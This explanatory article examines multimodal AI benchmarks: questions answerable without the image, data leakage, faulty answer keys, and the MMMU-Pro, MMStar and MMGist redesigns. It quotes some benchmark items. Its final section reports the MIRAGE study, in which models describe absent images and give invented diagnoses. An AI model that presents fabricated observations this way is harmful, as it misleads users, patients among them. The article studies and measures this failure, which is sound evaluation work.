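| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 80.7% | 81.6% |

The two laboratories' scores for GPT-5.2 differ by three points, as much as the gap between first and fourth place in Alibaba's comparison. Differences of that size between models may therefore come from the test settings rather than ability.

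Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the middle group of students and came within two points of the best group. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between the worst and middle groups. The comparison with students is approximate, because they answered only the 900 validation questions and Alibaba does not state which part of MMMU it used. The questions had also been public for more than two years by then, so data leakage could have helped the models.

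A score at the level of these students is still a real achievement, since it means that a single system can answer exam questions in 30 subjects about as well as seniors who each answered in one. Yue and colleagues argued from the start that a strong score is necessary for expert-level AI but not sufficient, because nobody has worked out which score corresponds to the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and because exams are only some of the tasks that such a system would face. A strong score does seem necessary, since a system that could not read a circuit diagram would hardly count as an expert in electronics. The fact that it is not sufficient matters more now that models score in the high eighties. Professional work with images also involves deciding which image to look at, noticing what nobody has asked about and checking a reading against other evidence, and a multiple-choice exam tests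 little of that.

The leading laboratories have since largely stopped using the original MMMU. ByteDance's next comparison, which includes a model from late April 2026, replaces MMMU with MMMU-Pro in its STEM section. *MMMU-Pro*, by Yue, Zheng and colleagues, describes a harder version without the questions that models could answer from the text alone. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, left both versions out of the results for its 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 and reported tests of visual mathematics, charts and basic visual skills instead. Researchers who work with smaller models still use the original, as Lin and colleagues did in October 2026.

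Independent testers also mostly run the harder version, MMMU-Pro, though Vals AI has stopped. Its *MMMU Pro* (2026) describes the test as saturated, with a top score of 90.64% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. Vals AI also states that the best models have slightly passed the best human experts, but its human score of 88.6% comes from students who answered the original MMMU questions, not the MMMU-Pro versions. Artificial Analysis still runs its *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, which includes models from November 2026 and ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first at 89%.

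## MMStar and MMGist: how many benchmark questions need the image

GPT-4 scored 33.8% on MMMU without the images, about ten points more than guessing would give. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined how common such results are across benchmarks and introduced MMStar, a new benchmark assembled from questions that seemed to need their images. In June 2026, Yuan and colleagues repeated the exercise with many more questions and much stronger models, and called their selection MMGist.

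Chen and colleagues first gave 22 text-only language models the questions and answer options from six benchmarks: MMMU, MMBench, SEED-Bench (everyday pictures), ScienceQA (science questions), AI2D (school science diagrams) and MathVista (mathematics with figures). Qwen1.5-72B, an open model, averaged 43.6% when the prompt included two worked examples, against 18.7% for guessing. It scored 42.4% on MMMU, higher than ten of the 16 multimodal models that the researchers tested with the images.

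### Two ways to answer without looking

Some benchmark questions can be answered from the text alone. One shows a map and asks for the capital of Nebraska, and another asks for the shape of "the round dirt circle". Chen and colleagues suggest changing the first to ask for the capital of the highlighted area, so that a model has to identify the state on the map. To estimate how common the problem was, they counted the questions that at least six of eight strong language models answered correctly from the text. These made up 57.2% of ScienceQA, 46.2% of AI2D and about a fifth of MMMU.

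The other cause is data leakage. Text-only models correctly answered some questions that do depend on the image. In one case, 16 of the 22 language models gave the right answer, and the researchers concluded that the models remembered the question from their training text. Multimodal training can leak questions too. When the researchers ran multimodal models without images, the models answered some questions that the language models inside them could not.

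A model gives the same answer whether it recalls a fact or the benchmark itself, so it is often impossible to tell from a single question which it did. Chen and colleagues therefore measured both over whole benchmarks.

### Multimodal gain and multimodal leakage

Their first measure, multimodal gain, is the image gain under another name. The second, multimodal leakage, compares the multimodal model with the language model it grew out of:

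multimodal leakage = accuracy without images − accuracy of the underlying language model, or zero if the result is negative

Both models see only text in this comparison, so any advantage of the multimodal model must come from its additional training. For GPT-4V, Chen and colleagues took GPT-4-Turbo as the underlying model. On MMMU the gain is 53.6 − 45.1 = 8.5 points, and the leakage is 45.1 − 41.2 = 3.9 points. The table gives the same calculation for all six benchmarks:

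| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-4-Turbo, text only | GPT-4V without images | GPT-4V with images | Gain | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 22.1% | 41.2% | 45.1% | 53.6% | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| AI2D | 23.8% | 59.7% | 62.5% | 75.3% | 12.8 | 2.8 |
| ScienceQA | 24.2% | 64.3% | 68.2% | 81.4% | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| MathVista | 17.9% | 24.2% | 25.4% | 44.7% | 19.3 | 1.2 |
| SEED-Bench | 24.3% | 10.1% | 28.4% | 71.6% | 43.2 | 18.3 |
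| MMBench | 0.0% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 69.6% | 52.0 | 5.4 |

The leakage figures need more caution than the gains because they also reflect differences in how often models refuse to answer. GPT-4-Turbo scored 10.1% on SEED-Bench, well below chance, and 26.8% when the prompt included two worked examples. Chen and colleagues used such examples to reduce refusals and show the models the expected format. Leakage calculated from the higher score would have been 1.6 points instead of 18.3.

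In the paper's most striking case, Sphinx-X-MoE, an open multimodal model, scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, 17.9 points more than its underlying language model. The two worked examples raised the language model's score by 9.4 points, and accounting for that gain would similarly reduce the leakage to 8.5 points. Even so, Sphinx-X-MoE scored only 44.8% with the images, 1.2 points more than without them.

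### The same model on MMMU and MMBench

Seeing the images raised GPT-4V's score by 8.5 points on MMMU and 52 points on MMBench. Some of that difference comes from the scoring, since MMBench's CircularEval gives almost no credit for guessing. If GPT-4V either knew an answer or picked one of four options at random, ordinary scoring would have given it about 38% on MMBench without the images and 77% with them. That 39-point gain would still be more than four times the gain on MMMU. The 38% may be too low, since a model that can rule out one or two options from the text does better than a random guesser.

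Most of GPT-4V's correct answers on MMBench depended on the images, but on MMMU it could reach 84% of its score without them. In 2024, MMBench was therefore a much better test of a new vision encoder than MMMU, although MMMU was harder and more highly regarded.

Liu and colleagues, who created MMBench, measured 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo without images, compared with 12.2% in the MMStar paper. Their figure is for the revised MMBench of April 2024, released a month after the MMStar paper, so the revision probably removed many questions that could be answered from the text alone.

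As in the caption test on MMMU, a small image gain may reflect a weak model as well as questions that do not need the images. Both were factors in 2024. GPT-4V scored 45.1% without images, twice the chance level, so many questions did not need them. Progress since then shows that GPT-4V also failed to use many images that would have helped. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists 88.8% on MMMU for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best score in its survey, while the text-only models in the MMGist audit averaged 51.2%. These are different models, so the difference is not an image gain, but it is hard to see how a model could reach 88.8% through text shortcuts alone.

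Researchers can write questions that depend much more on the picture. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models scored 34 to 61 points lower on its easiest type of question without the images.

### Choosing 1,500 questions for MMStar

Chen and colleagues pooled 22,401 questions from the six benchmarks and had them answered by eight text-only models, two closed and six open with at least 20 billion parameters. They kept only the questions that at most two models answered correctly, which left 11,607, or about half.

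This rule also removed many questions that did need the image, because if all eight models guessed independently on a four-option question, three or more would be right about 32% of the time. It kept questions that only two of the models could answer from the text.

Three experts then read the remaining questions and picked 1,500. They checked that each answer depended on the image and favoured questions that require more than simple recognition. To get a range of difficulty, they considered how many of 16 multimodal models had answered each question correctly. MMStar has 250 questions for each of six abilities: coarse perception (such as the style or scene of a picture), fine-grained perception (such as counting and locating objects), reasoning about objects, logical reasoning, science and technology, and mathematics.

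The 22 language models scored between 7.2% and 26.4% on the finished benchmark, where guessing gives 24.6%. Eight of them had been used to filter the questions, so their low scores are partly a result of that selection. The other 14 are a fairer test, and they also scored close to chance or below it. But none had more than 13 billion parameters, and a stronger language model might have done better.

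GPT-4V scored highest among the multimodal models on MMStar, with 57.1%. It scored 76.6% on coarse perception but only 51.4% on fine-grained perception. With low-resolution images, its overall score fell to 46.1%. The language model and the questions were the same in both runs, so 11 points depended on visual detail. This is better evidence that MMStar tests vision than the 43.6-point gain from adding images, which is inflated because GPT-4V scored 13.5% without them, well below chance. Measured from chance, the gain would be 32.5 points.

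### MMStar re-examined in 2026

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* applied the no-image test to MMStar itself in October 2026, using three small models, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and two open ones. On 303 of the 1,500 questions (20.2%), the models' average accuracy was the same without the image as with it.

The three models' average score was the same with and without the image on 20.2% of the questions, but many such ties arise by chance. With three models, the average on any question can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the two runs often match. To estimate how many ties chance produces, the researchers shuffled the no-image results among the questions 999 times and counted the ties each time. The average was 17.0%. Chance does not explain the remaining 3.2 points, or about 48 questions. This excess was largest in science and technology and in mathematics, where a model can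 most easily use knowledge in place of the picture. There was no excess in coarse perception.

The models also could not answer most of the tied questions even with the image. All three were wrong with and without it on 164 of them, and all three were correct from the text alone on only 26. By this measure, MMStar's filtering has worked well, at least against small models. GPT-5 nano makes the comparison less clear because it gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions when the image was missing.

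The same audit also found 134 questions, 8.9% of MMStar, on which every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option and the answer key had another. Some of these keys are probably wrong, but the models may instead share a mistake. When two of the three models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. The suspect questions were most common in fine-grained perception, where they made up 14.4% of the questions. Until people have checked them, a difference of a few points between two strong models on that part of MMStar means little.

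### The three filters of MMGist

Yuan and colleagues collected 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, including MMMU, MMMU-Pro, AI2D and MathVista but not MMBench. They looked for three defects, one after the other:

| Filter | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Models can answer from the text | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Nearly all models answer correctly | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| The key, wording or scoring is faulty | 1,569 | 7,262 |

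For the first filter, five smaller models from five companies, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered every question eight times without the image. The researchers removed a question if more than half of its 40 answers were correct, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. This eliminated 40.7% of the pool. Accuracy without the image was highest on AI2D, at 66.7%, and was 51.2% on MMMU.

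The 40.7% depends on the rule as well as on the benchmarks. *DatBench* (Joshi, Yin and colleagues, January 2026), an audit of 33 datasets, removed 54% of its questions for the same defect. For many datasets with open-ended answers, it discarded a question if even one of 27 small models got it right without the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a similar rule that removes every question any of the compared models can answer without the image. MMGist's threshold is more lenient. It keeps a four-option question that text-only models get right 45% of the time, although guessing would give only 25%.

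The second filter removed saturated questions. Twelve multimodal models, from light to flagship versions, answered each remaining question eight times with the image, and the researchers dropped any question with an average accuracy above 90%. CountBench, a test of counting objects in pictures, lost 74.1% of its remaining questions. ZeroBench, designed to be impossible for the models of early 2025, lost none.

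Before any filtering, 49.7% of the 23,250 questions, or about 11,550, were saturated by this standard. The second filter found only 4,954 of them, so the first must already have removed roughly 6,600. So about 70% of the questions that models could answer from the text were saturated, compared with 36% of the others. Much of the saturation in image benchmarks therefore comes from questions that never tested vision. The 36% still reflects real progress, because most of those questions seem to need the image and even the light models now answer them.

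The third filter looked for questions that models get wrong because the answer key is wrong, the question allows several answers, or the scoring program rejects a correct answer over its wording or rounding. Five simple rules, such as "no model ever got it right", flagged 5,477 questions. Five strong models then judged each one, received one another's verdicts and judged again. People reviewed the questions that at least three models agreed were faulty and confirmed 1,569 of them, nearly 18% of the questions that had survived the first two filters.

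When every model fails a question, that alone is weak evidence that the question is faulty. For 695 of the questions, none of the 12 models ever gave a correct answer, but people found defects in only 27.8% of them. The rest were too hard for current models.

Joshi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge the questions that all of their small models had failed, and removed 2.5% of MMBench, 4.2% of AI2D and 24.3% of MMMU-Pro as faulty. The MMMU-Pro figure is probably too high, because they told GPT-5.2 to reject a question when in doubt, and small models fail many legitimate exam questions.

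After all three filters, 31.2% of the original questions remained. Only 15.7% of MMMU's questions were kept, compared with 96.0% of ZeroBench's. The questions removed from MMMU may still be good exam questions. For example, one that a model can answer from knowledge of pharmacology may be a fair test of pharmacology. But many of them are saturated, and they are of little use for comparing how well current models see.

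### Why the rankings hardly changed

Yuan and colleagues tested 27 models on both the full pool and the 7,262 selected questions. The average score fell by 20.3 points, from about 62% to 42%, but the order of the models stayed almost the same. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.98, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro took the first three places both times, and 21 of the 27 models moved by at most one place.

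This is a reasonable defence of using the old benchmarks to rank models. Anyone who used them to choose between a weak model and a strong one would have chosen correctly, even though some questions could be answered from the text alone and some answer keys were wrong.

The correlation of 0.98 is a weaker defence than it seems. The selected questions were part of the full pool, so the two rankings share some of their evidence. The models' scores on the full pool also ranged from 39.7% to 77.3%, and almost any set of questions puts models that far apart in the right order. Joshi and colleagues found in their own data that even random subsets of questions soon reproduced the ranking from the full set, because the models fell into distinct tiers of ability. They concluded that a high rank correlation is weak evidence of the quality of the individual questions.

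Buyers and developers usually care about smaller differences, and the filtering affected these. GPT-5 scored 70.0% on the full pool and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, scored 69.6%. On the selected questions, the open model led by 54.1% to 49.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell four places in the ranking and GPT-5 Mini fell two. Both were used in the first filter to select questions, which may have put them at a disadvantage because such a filter tends to remove questions that the models used in it answered well. That cannot fully explain the drops, because the other three models used in that filter kept their places or rose.

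A stable ranking also does not show that a benchmark measures visual ability. Companies with strong language models often have strong vision encoders too, so a test of either ability can rank models in much the same order. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives an example. It takes a benchmark in which models write about the subject of a picture, and rewrites 1,806 questions so that the text names the subject and no picture is needed. On this text-only version, nearly every model scored 10 to 20 points higher, but the ranking stayed broadly the same.

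On the questions that test expert knowledge, which come from MMMU and MMMU-Pro, the 27 models averaged 72.9% before the filtering and 40.3% after it. The 72.9% figure would be a badly misleading estimate of the share of expert images that models understand. The 40.3% figure doesn't measure that share either, because the filters deliberately removed the questions that models find easy.

Yuan and colleagues also report that the selected questions separate models 78% better. They measure this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average, and most of the increase comes from the lower average. The standard deviation, calculated from the published scores, grew only about 20%, from about 9.6 to 11.5 points. That is still a useful improvement for a test with less than a third of the questions.

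### The abilities that stayed weakest

The table gives the average of the 27 models on each ability after filtering, with the best score that any of them reached:

| Ability | Typical source | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual logic | LogicVista, ZeroBench | 22.5% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | SLAKE, MedXpertQA | 32.1% | 58.0% |
| Science and mathematics | MathVista, MathVision | 36.8% | 62.6% |
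| Expert knowledge | MMMU, MMMU-Pro | 40.3% | 70.2% |
| Visual perception | BLINK, RealWorldQA | 52.4% | 75.4% |
| Diagrams and text in images | AI2D, OCRBench | 56.4% | 82.3% |
| Spatial understanding | EmbSpatial-Bench, CountBench | 60.4% | 79.7% |

Models did worst on visual logic by a wide margin. LogicVista consists of puzzles like those in intelligence tests, where a model must choose the next picture in a sequence. The average score fell only 8.6 points during the filtering, which suggests that most of these questions needed the image and were difficult from the start. But the score is also low partly because ZeroBench contains questions that earlier models had failed.

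Yuan and colleagues also sorted the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the test. They attributed 41.5% to faulty reasoning about things the model had seen correctly, 22.8% to perception and 17.9% to missing knowledge. The rest were misunderstandings and calculation errors. Weaker models may make more perception errors.

Longer reasoning helped models most in science and mathematics and least in visual perception, since it does little for a model that has misread the picture. When five models went from low to high reasoning effort, their average score rose from 38.9% to 49.1% in science and mathematics and from 27.2% to 31.2% in visual logic, but only from 59.2% to 60.7% in visual perception.

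After the filtering, the larger open models came within four points of the closed ones on diagrams and on spatial understanding, but trailed them by 16.5 points on expert knowledge. Removing questions that text alone can answer does not remove the need for knowledge, because a question can require both knowledge and the image.

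## MMMU-Pro: removing questions that text alone can answer

MMGist's filters removed 84% of MMMU's questions. Yue, Zheng and colleagues had tried to fix their own benchmark almost two years earlier, in September 2024, by releasing MMMU-Pro, which keeps 1,730 of the questions. MMStar and MMGist only select questions, but MMMU-Pro also changes them. Most now have ten options instead of four, and each has a second version with the question inside the image.

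### How the team changed the questions

To find questions that a language model could answer without the image, the MMMU-Pro team first gave the MMMU questions to four open text-only models (Llama 3, Qwen2, Yi-1.5 and Mixtral). The models had to choose an option even when they responded that the image was necessary. Each model answered every question ten times. The team dropped a question if at least three of the four models got it right more than five times, then drew 1,800 questions from the rest, 60 for each of the 30 subjects.

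The repetition makes it unlikely that lucky guesses will remove a sound question. A model that guesses afresh each time among four options gets more than five of ten right only about 2% of the time. The rule is also lenient because it keeps a question even if two of the four models always answer it correctly. Its results depend on what language models could answer in 2024, and the mirage study reports how newer models do on MMMU-Pro without images.

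Llama 3 answered one question without seeing its image because the options gave the answer away. The question asks for the labels of five stages in a figure of an infection by a bacteriophage, a virus that attacks bacteria. The stages are attachment, penetration, biosynthesis, maturation and lysis, in which the cell bursts. One option lists them in that order. The other three describe impossible infections, such as a virus that enters the cell before attaching to it. Llama 3 replied that it could not see the image but that the standard sequence pointed to the first option. The figure would matter only if its labels ran out of order, which is unusual in a textbook. Adding options would not have fixed this question, because any other order of the same five stages is also impossible.

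For the remaining questions, GPT-4o wrote additional wrong options, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 screened out unsuitable ones, and human reviewers checked the results in two rounds. They also dropped 70 questions that had no clear connection to their image. Some questions still have fewer than ten options, so random guessing scores 12.8% rather than 10%.

Annotators then displayed each question with its image on a simulated screen and took a screenshot or photo, varying the background, font and text size. In this vision-only setting, the model must read the question and options from the picture, as it does when a user sends a screenshot of a homework problem. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the ten-option score and the vision-only score.

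### Where GPT-4o lost 19 points

The table gives the 2024 scores of five models at each stage. The first column is the validation part of the original MMMU.

| Model | MMMU | Filtered, four options | Ten options | Vision-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.4% | 55.3% | 39.9% | 35.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8% | 52.3% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
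| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9% | 46.8% | 35.9% | 14.1% |
| Random guessing | 22.1% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 12.4% |

Removing the questions that text alone can answer lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.4 points, the extra options by 10.7 and the vision-only setting by 4.3. The filtering therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the total drop. This share is approximate because only 577 of the 1,730 questions come from the validation set, so the scores before and after filtering mostly cover different questions. In any case, the filtering could not have lowered GPT-4o's score much, since the model still answered nearly two thirds of the remaining questions correctly.

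The largest drop came from the extra options, and a simple model shows how much of it is lost luck. Suppose GPT-4o knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, where *c* is the chance level:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *c*

With four options, GPT-4o scores 64.7% and random guessing scores *c* = 24.9%. If GPT-4o guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, it knows *k* = 53.0% of the answers. With ten options, *c* is 12.8%, so knowing the same answers would give it a score of 53.0 + 47.0 × 0.128 = 59.0%. That is 5.7 points lower, about half of the actual 10.7-point drop. By the same calculation, fewer correct guesses would account for 5.8 of the 8.7 points that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost and 7.2 of the 15.4 that GPT-4o mini lost.

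Partial knowledge probably explains much of the rest. A model that can rule out two of four options has an even chance of guessing correctly, but among ten options it may have five plausible ones left. Yue, Zheng and colleagues noticed that models often picked the option closest to their result without reaching a definite answer, and extra options give them more wrong answers close to that result. Some of the new options may also be defensible answers that the reviewers overlooked.

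The images and questions are the same in both runs, so the 10.7-point drop is not a loss of visual understanding. The ten-option score is a better estimate of GPT-4o's ability on these questions because it includes fewer lucky guesses.

### Reading the question from the picture

The vision-only setting changes what a model has to see. GPT-4o scored 4.3 points lower in it, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open model, scored 14 points lower, and VILA-1.5-40B scored barely above chance. The obvious explanation would be that the models misread the text, so Yue, Zheng and colleagues tested this by asking them to copy out the question and options. They scored each copy by counting the single-character edits needed to turn it into the original, dividing by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1.

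GPT-4o copied the text of the vision-only questions with 92.3% accuracy. Two open models, LLaVA-OneVision-72B and InternVL2-Llama3-76B, copied it with 87.8% and 88.1% accuracy, but answered 24.0% and 38.0% of the vision-only questions correctly. Telling GPT-4o to write out the question before solving it raised its accuracy only from 49.4% to 49.7%. The researchers also sorted 60 of its vision-only errors and attributed 46% to faulty reasoning. Text recognition was not the main problem even among the perception errors. A lost minus sign hardly changes copying accuracy and can still ruin a calculation, but these results make it unlikely that poor reading explains most of the drop.

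GPT-4o's answers were also much shorter in the vision-only setting, with more words describing the question than analysing it. Yue, Zheng and colleagues suggest that processing the picture may leave the model less capacity for reasoning. Shorter reasoning can lower scores on this benchmark. With typed questions and ten options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% when it answered directly and 55.0% when it worked step by step. That 12.3-point gap is larger than the seven points it lost in the vision-only setting.

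### Why models reason less about pictured text

MMMU-Pro cannot separate the effect of presenting text as an image from the difficulty of the diagrams. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (March 2026), Sun, Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving seven models questions that need no diagram, both as typed text and as an image. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% when the problems were typed and 30.7% when they were images. Its average reply shrank from 617 characters to 32, because it mostly gave an answer without any working. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, by contrast, scored about 96% in both formats.

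Sun and colleagues then sorted 5,245 errors by cause. Calculation mistakes made up 11.1% of errors with typed text and 16.7% with text shown as an image, while the shares due to missing knowledge and faulty logic hardly changed. They concluded that image input makes models less likely to reason step by step but does little harm to their knowledge or logic.

To fix this, the researchers have the model solve typed problems and keep the solutions that reach the right answer. They then pair each solution with a picture of the same problem and train the model to produce that solution from the picture. On GSM8K, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on pictured problems from 30.7% to 92.7%, close to its score on typed ones. The researchers trained only the language model, so the unchanged vision encoder must already have been passing on nearly everything needed to read the problems.

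The same training did not help with MMMU-Pro's screenshots, where accuracy changed by at most 1.33 points. Sun and colleagues ran MMMU-Pro only to check that the training had not damaged other abilities. One of the two trained models, InternVL3-8B, gained six to seven points on MMMU-Pro's typed questions, so its gap between typed and pictured questions widened. A habit of answering too briefly may explain part of the drop on MMMU-Pro, but the evidence for this comes from questions without diagrams.

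The size of the gap also depends on how the text looks. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, changing only the font shifted accuracy by up to 38 points, and accuracy was lowest with handwriting. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 77.3% with images of the pages and 51.9% with the extracted text. A model's vision-only score on MMMU-Pro therefore depends partly on the fonts and backgrounds the annotators chose.

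### MMEvalPro: adding questions instead of removing them

*MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead adds two questions, written by graduate students, to each of 2,138 multiple-choice questions from MMMU, ScienceQA and MathVista. The perception question asks about something visible in the image, and the knowledge question asks for a fact or rule that the solution uses. A metric called Genuine Accuracy gives a model credit only if it answers all three correctly.

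In one example, the lines bisecting angles B and C of triangle ABC meet at a point O. Angle A is 110°, and the task is to find angle BOC. Angles B and C add up to 70° and their halves to 35°, so BOC is 180° − 35° = 145°. GPT-4o got this right. The perception question asks how many triangles the figure contains, and GPT-4o answered five instead of two. The knowledge question asks for the general rule linking angles A and BOC, and GPT-4o chose the wrong formula, although it had just used the right one.

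The example is good evidence of inconsistency but weak evidence of failed vision. The text of the original question contains everything needed to solve it, so a model can reach 145° without using the figure or counting triangles. A wrong answer to the perception question shows that the model misread the figure, but not that it guessed the first answer.

Genuine Accuracy separates models that see the image from models that do not. On the questions taken from MMMU, GPT-4o scored 54.9% with the images and 46.1% without them under ordinary scoring. Its Genuine Accuracy was 25.1% with the images and 8.7% without, because a model without the picture usually fails the perception question. Genuine Accuracy understates how well a model does on each question, since it requires correct answers to all three questions in a set. GPT-4o answered 63% of the perception questions and 55% of the knowledge questions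 correctly, but if its three answers in each set had been unrelated, it would have passed all three only 19% of the time. Averaged over the three sources, the best model reached a Genuine Accuracy of 31.2% and graduate students reached 62.9%.

This method keeps the original question and gives some indication of which ability failed, which MMMU-Pro cannot do. It takes far more labour, because people had to write and check 4,276 new questions.

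### A human score that nobody measured

Huang and colleagues tested people on their questions, while Yue, Zheng and colleagues estimated human accuracy on MMMU-Pro from the answers that 90 students had given to the original MMMU. The estimates cover the 577 questions that MMMU-Pro shares with MMMU's validation set. The best group of students answered 511 of them correctly (88.6%). In 45 cases they did not write out a solution, and the researchers treated these answers as guesses that would mostly be wrong with more options, which lowered the total to 493 (85.4%). The estimates for the other two groups are 80.8% and 73.0%.

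The method assumes that extra options never mislead a student who writes out a solution, although wrong options close to the correct answer clearly mislead models. It also assumes, plausibly, that people do equally well when the question is shown as a screenshot. The larger uncertainty is whom the students represent. Huang and colleagues' graduate students scored only 49.2% on the MMMU questions, below GPT-4o's 54.9%, perhaps because many of the questions were outside their fields.

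### What MMMU-Pro can still show in late 2026

The top score that Vals AI listed in September 2026, 90.64%, comes from the four-option format with typed questions, so the 2024 score to compare it with is GPT-4o's 64.7%. Vals AI's own run of GPT-4o gave a similar 64.0%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies ten options and one attempt at each of the 1,730 questions, so the score to compare its results with is GPT-4o's 54.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra both score 89% on Artificial Analysis' list.

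Under the guessing model, the leaderboard scores of 90.64% with four options and 89% with ten both correspond to answering about 87% of the questions without guessing. The extra options lowered GPT-4o's score by almost 11 points in 2024, but they now make little difference to the top scores because the best models need to guess on few questions.

Both scores are above the estimates for the best group of students. They are also further evidence that *DatBench* rejected too many MMMU-Pro questions as faulty, since a model could hardly agree with about 90% of the answer keys if 24% of the questions were faulty. Nobody has established how much of the remaining 10% is due to hard images, missing knowledge or bad keys.

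The order of the leading models means little, because the top ten on Vals AI's list are within 2.4 points of one another and Vals AI puts the standard deviation of a score at about one point. A few low scores on the list are clearly failures of the test run. Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.8%, below random guessing, while the lighter Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.9%. Answers that the scoring program could not read, or that hit the length limit, would produce such a result.

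A gain on MMMU-Pro may not come from better vision either. In Yuan and colleagues' reasoning-effort test, the average score on the filtered MMMU and MMMU-Pro questions rose from 53.9% to 60.1%, while visual perception barely changed.

Yue, Zheng and colleagues used the benchmark to compare vision encoders, but the result was inconclusive. They trained two models that differed only in the encoder, one that had learned from images alone and one that had learned from images paired with text. On the vision-only questions, the models scored 17.4% and 16.7% respectively. The researchers took this as a sign that the first encoder was better, but the difference is about 12 questions, and both scores are close to the 12.4% expected from guessing.

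The vision-only setting is the most informative part of MMMU-Pro for leading models, but it gets the least attention. Vals AI used only typed questions, and Artificial Analysis runs only one of the two versions (1,730 questions), so neither reports the official average across both. The whole test is still informative for smaller models because their scores vary widely. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scores 46% on Vals AI's list.

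Benchmark makers usually respond to saturation by releasing a harder version, and *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) gives MMMU-Pro as an example. The paper proposes a reusable alternative called answer pooling, in which questions that share a context also share one pool of answers, and the model has to match each question to its answer. Some correct answers are removed from the pool, so the right reply to their questions is "none". Artificial Analysis has added tests that resemble professional work. In one of them, a model has to find what it needs in architectural drawings, engineering schematics or clinical scans and then produce the document that a professional would.

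## The mirage study: answers about images that were never supplied

MMStar, MMMU-Pro and MMGist all screen for questions that models can answer without the picture. *MIRAGE*, a March 2026 paper by Mohammad Asadi, Jack O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University, examines what models write when the picture is missing. If someone asks about an X-ray but the file never arrives, the model should say it has no image. Leading models often describe the X-ray anyway, which the paper calls a mirage. In an ordinary hallucination, by contrast, a model adds false details to its description of an image it did receive.

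### Phantom-0 and the mirage rate

Phantom-0 is a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that do not exist, with ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates, handwriting, birds and circuit diagrams. The researchers sent each question on its own, without further instructions. If a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added a sentence telling the model to answer from the image.

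GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither. It averaged above 60% for the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers also told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, an instruction typical of benchmark testing, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

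The models gave specific details about images they had not received. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to name an object in the sky, three models answered Saturn, Mars and the Moon.

The exact rates deserve some caution because this rule would count an empty reply, or a refusal on other grounds, as a mirage if it didn't mention the missing image. Asadi and colleagues also found fewer mirages in the companies' chat products than in the programming interfaces that developers use. Adding the false line "Number of attachments: 1" to the question raised the chat products' rates to similar levels. Software could easily send the same line after a failed upload.

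In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, brain scan, heart tracing, tissue slide and photograph of a mole, 200 times each, without supplying any of the images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but together they were outnumbered by diseases, including heart attacks that need immediate treatment, melanoma and other cancers. The request for a "final diagnosis" may have encouraged the model to find something wrong, but patients also ask for diagnoses.

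### The mirage score

To find out how well models do on benchmarks in this state, Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. They removed the images and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The mirage score compares the result with the model's normal accuracy:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

The models averaged 70–80%. Scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the researchers report that the medical ones were at the upper end. For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, the paper also gives the number of questions that each model answered correctly without images, from which the mirage scores follow:

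| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% |
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
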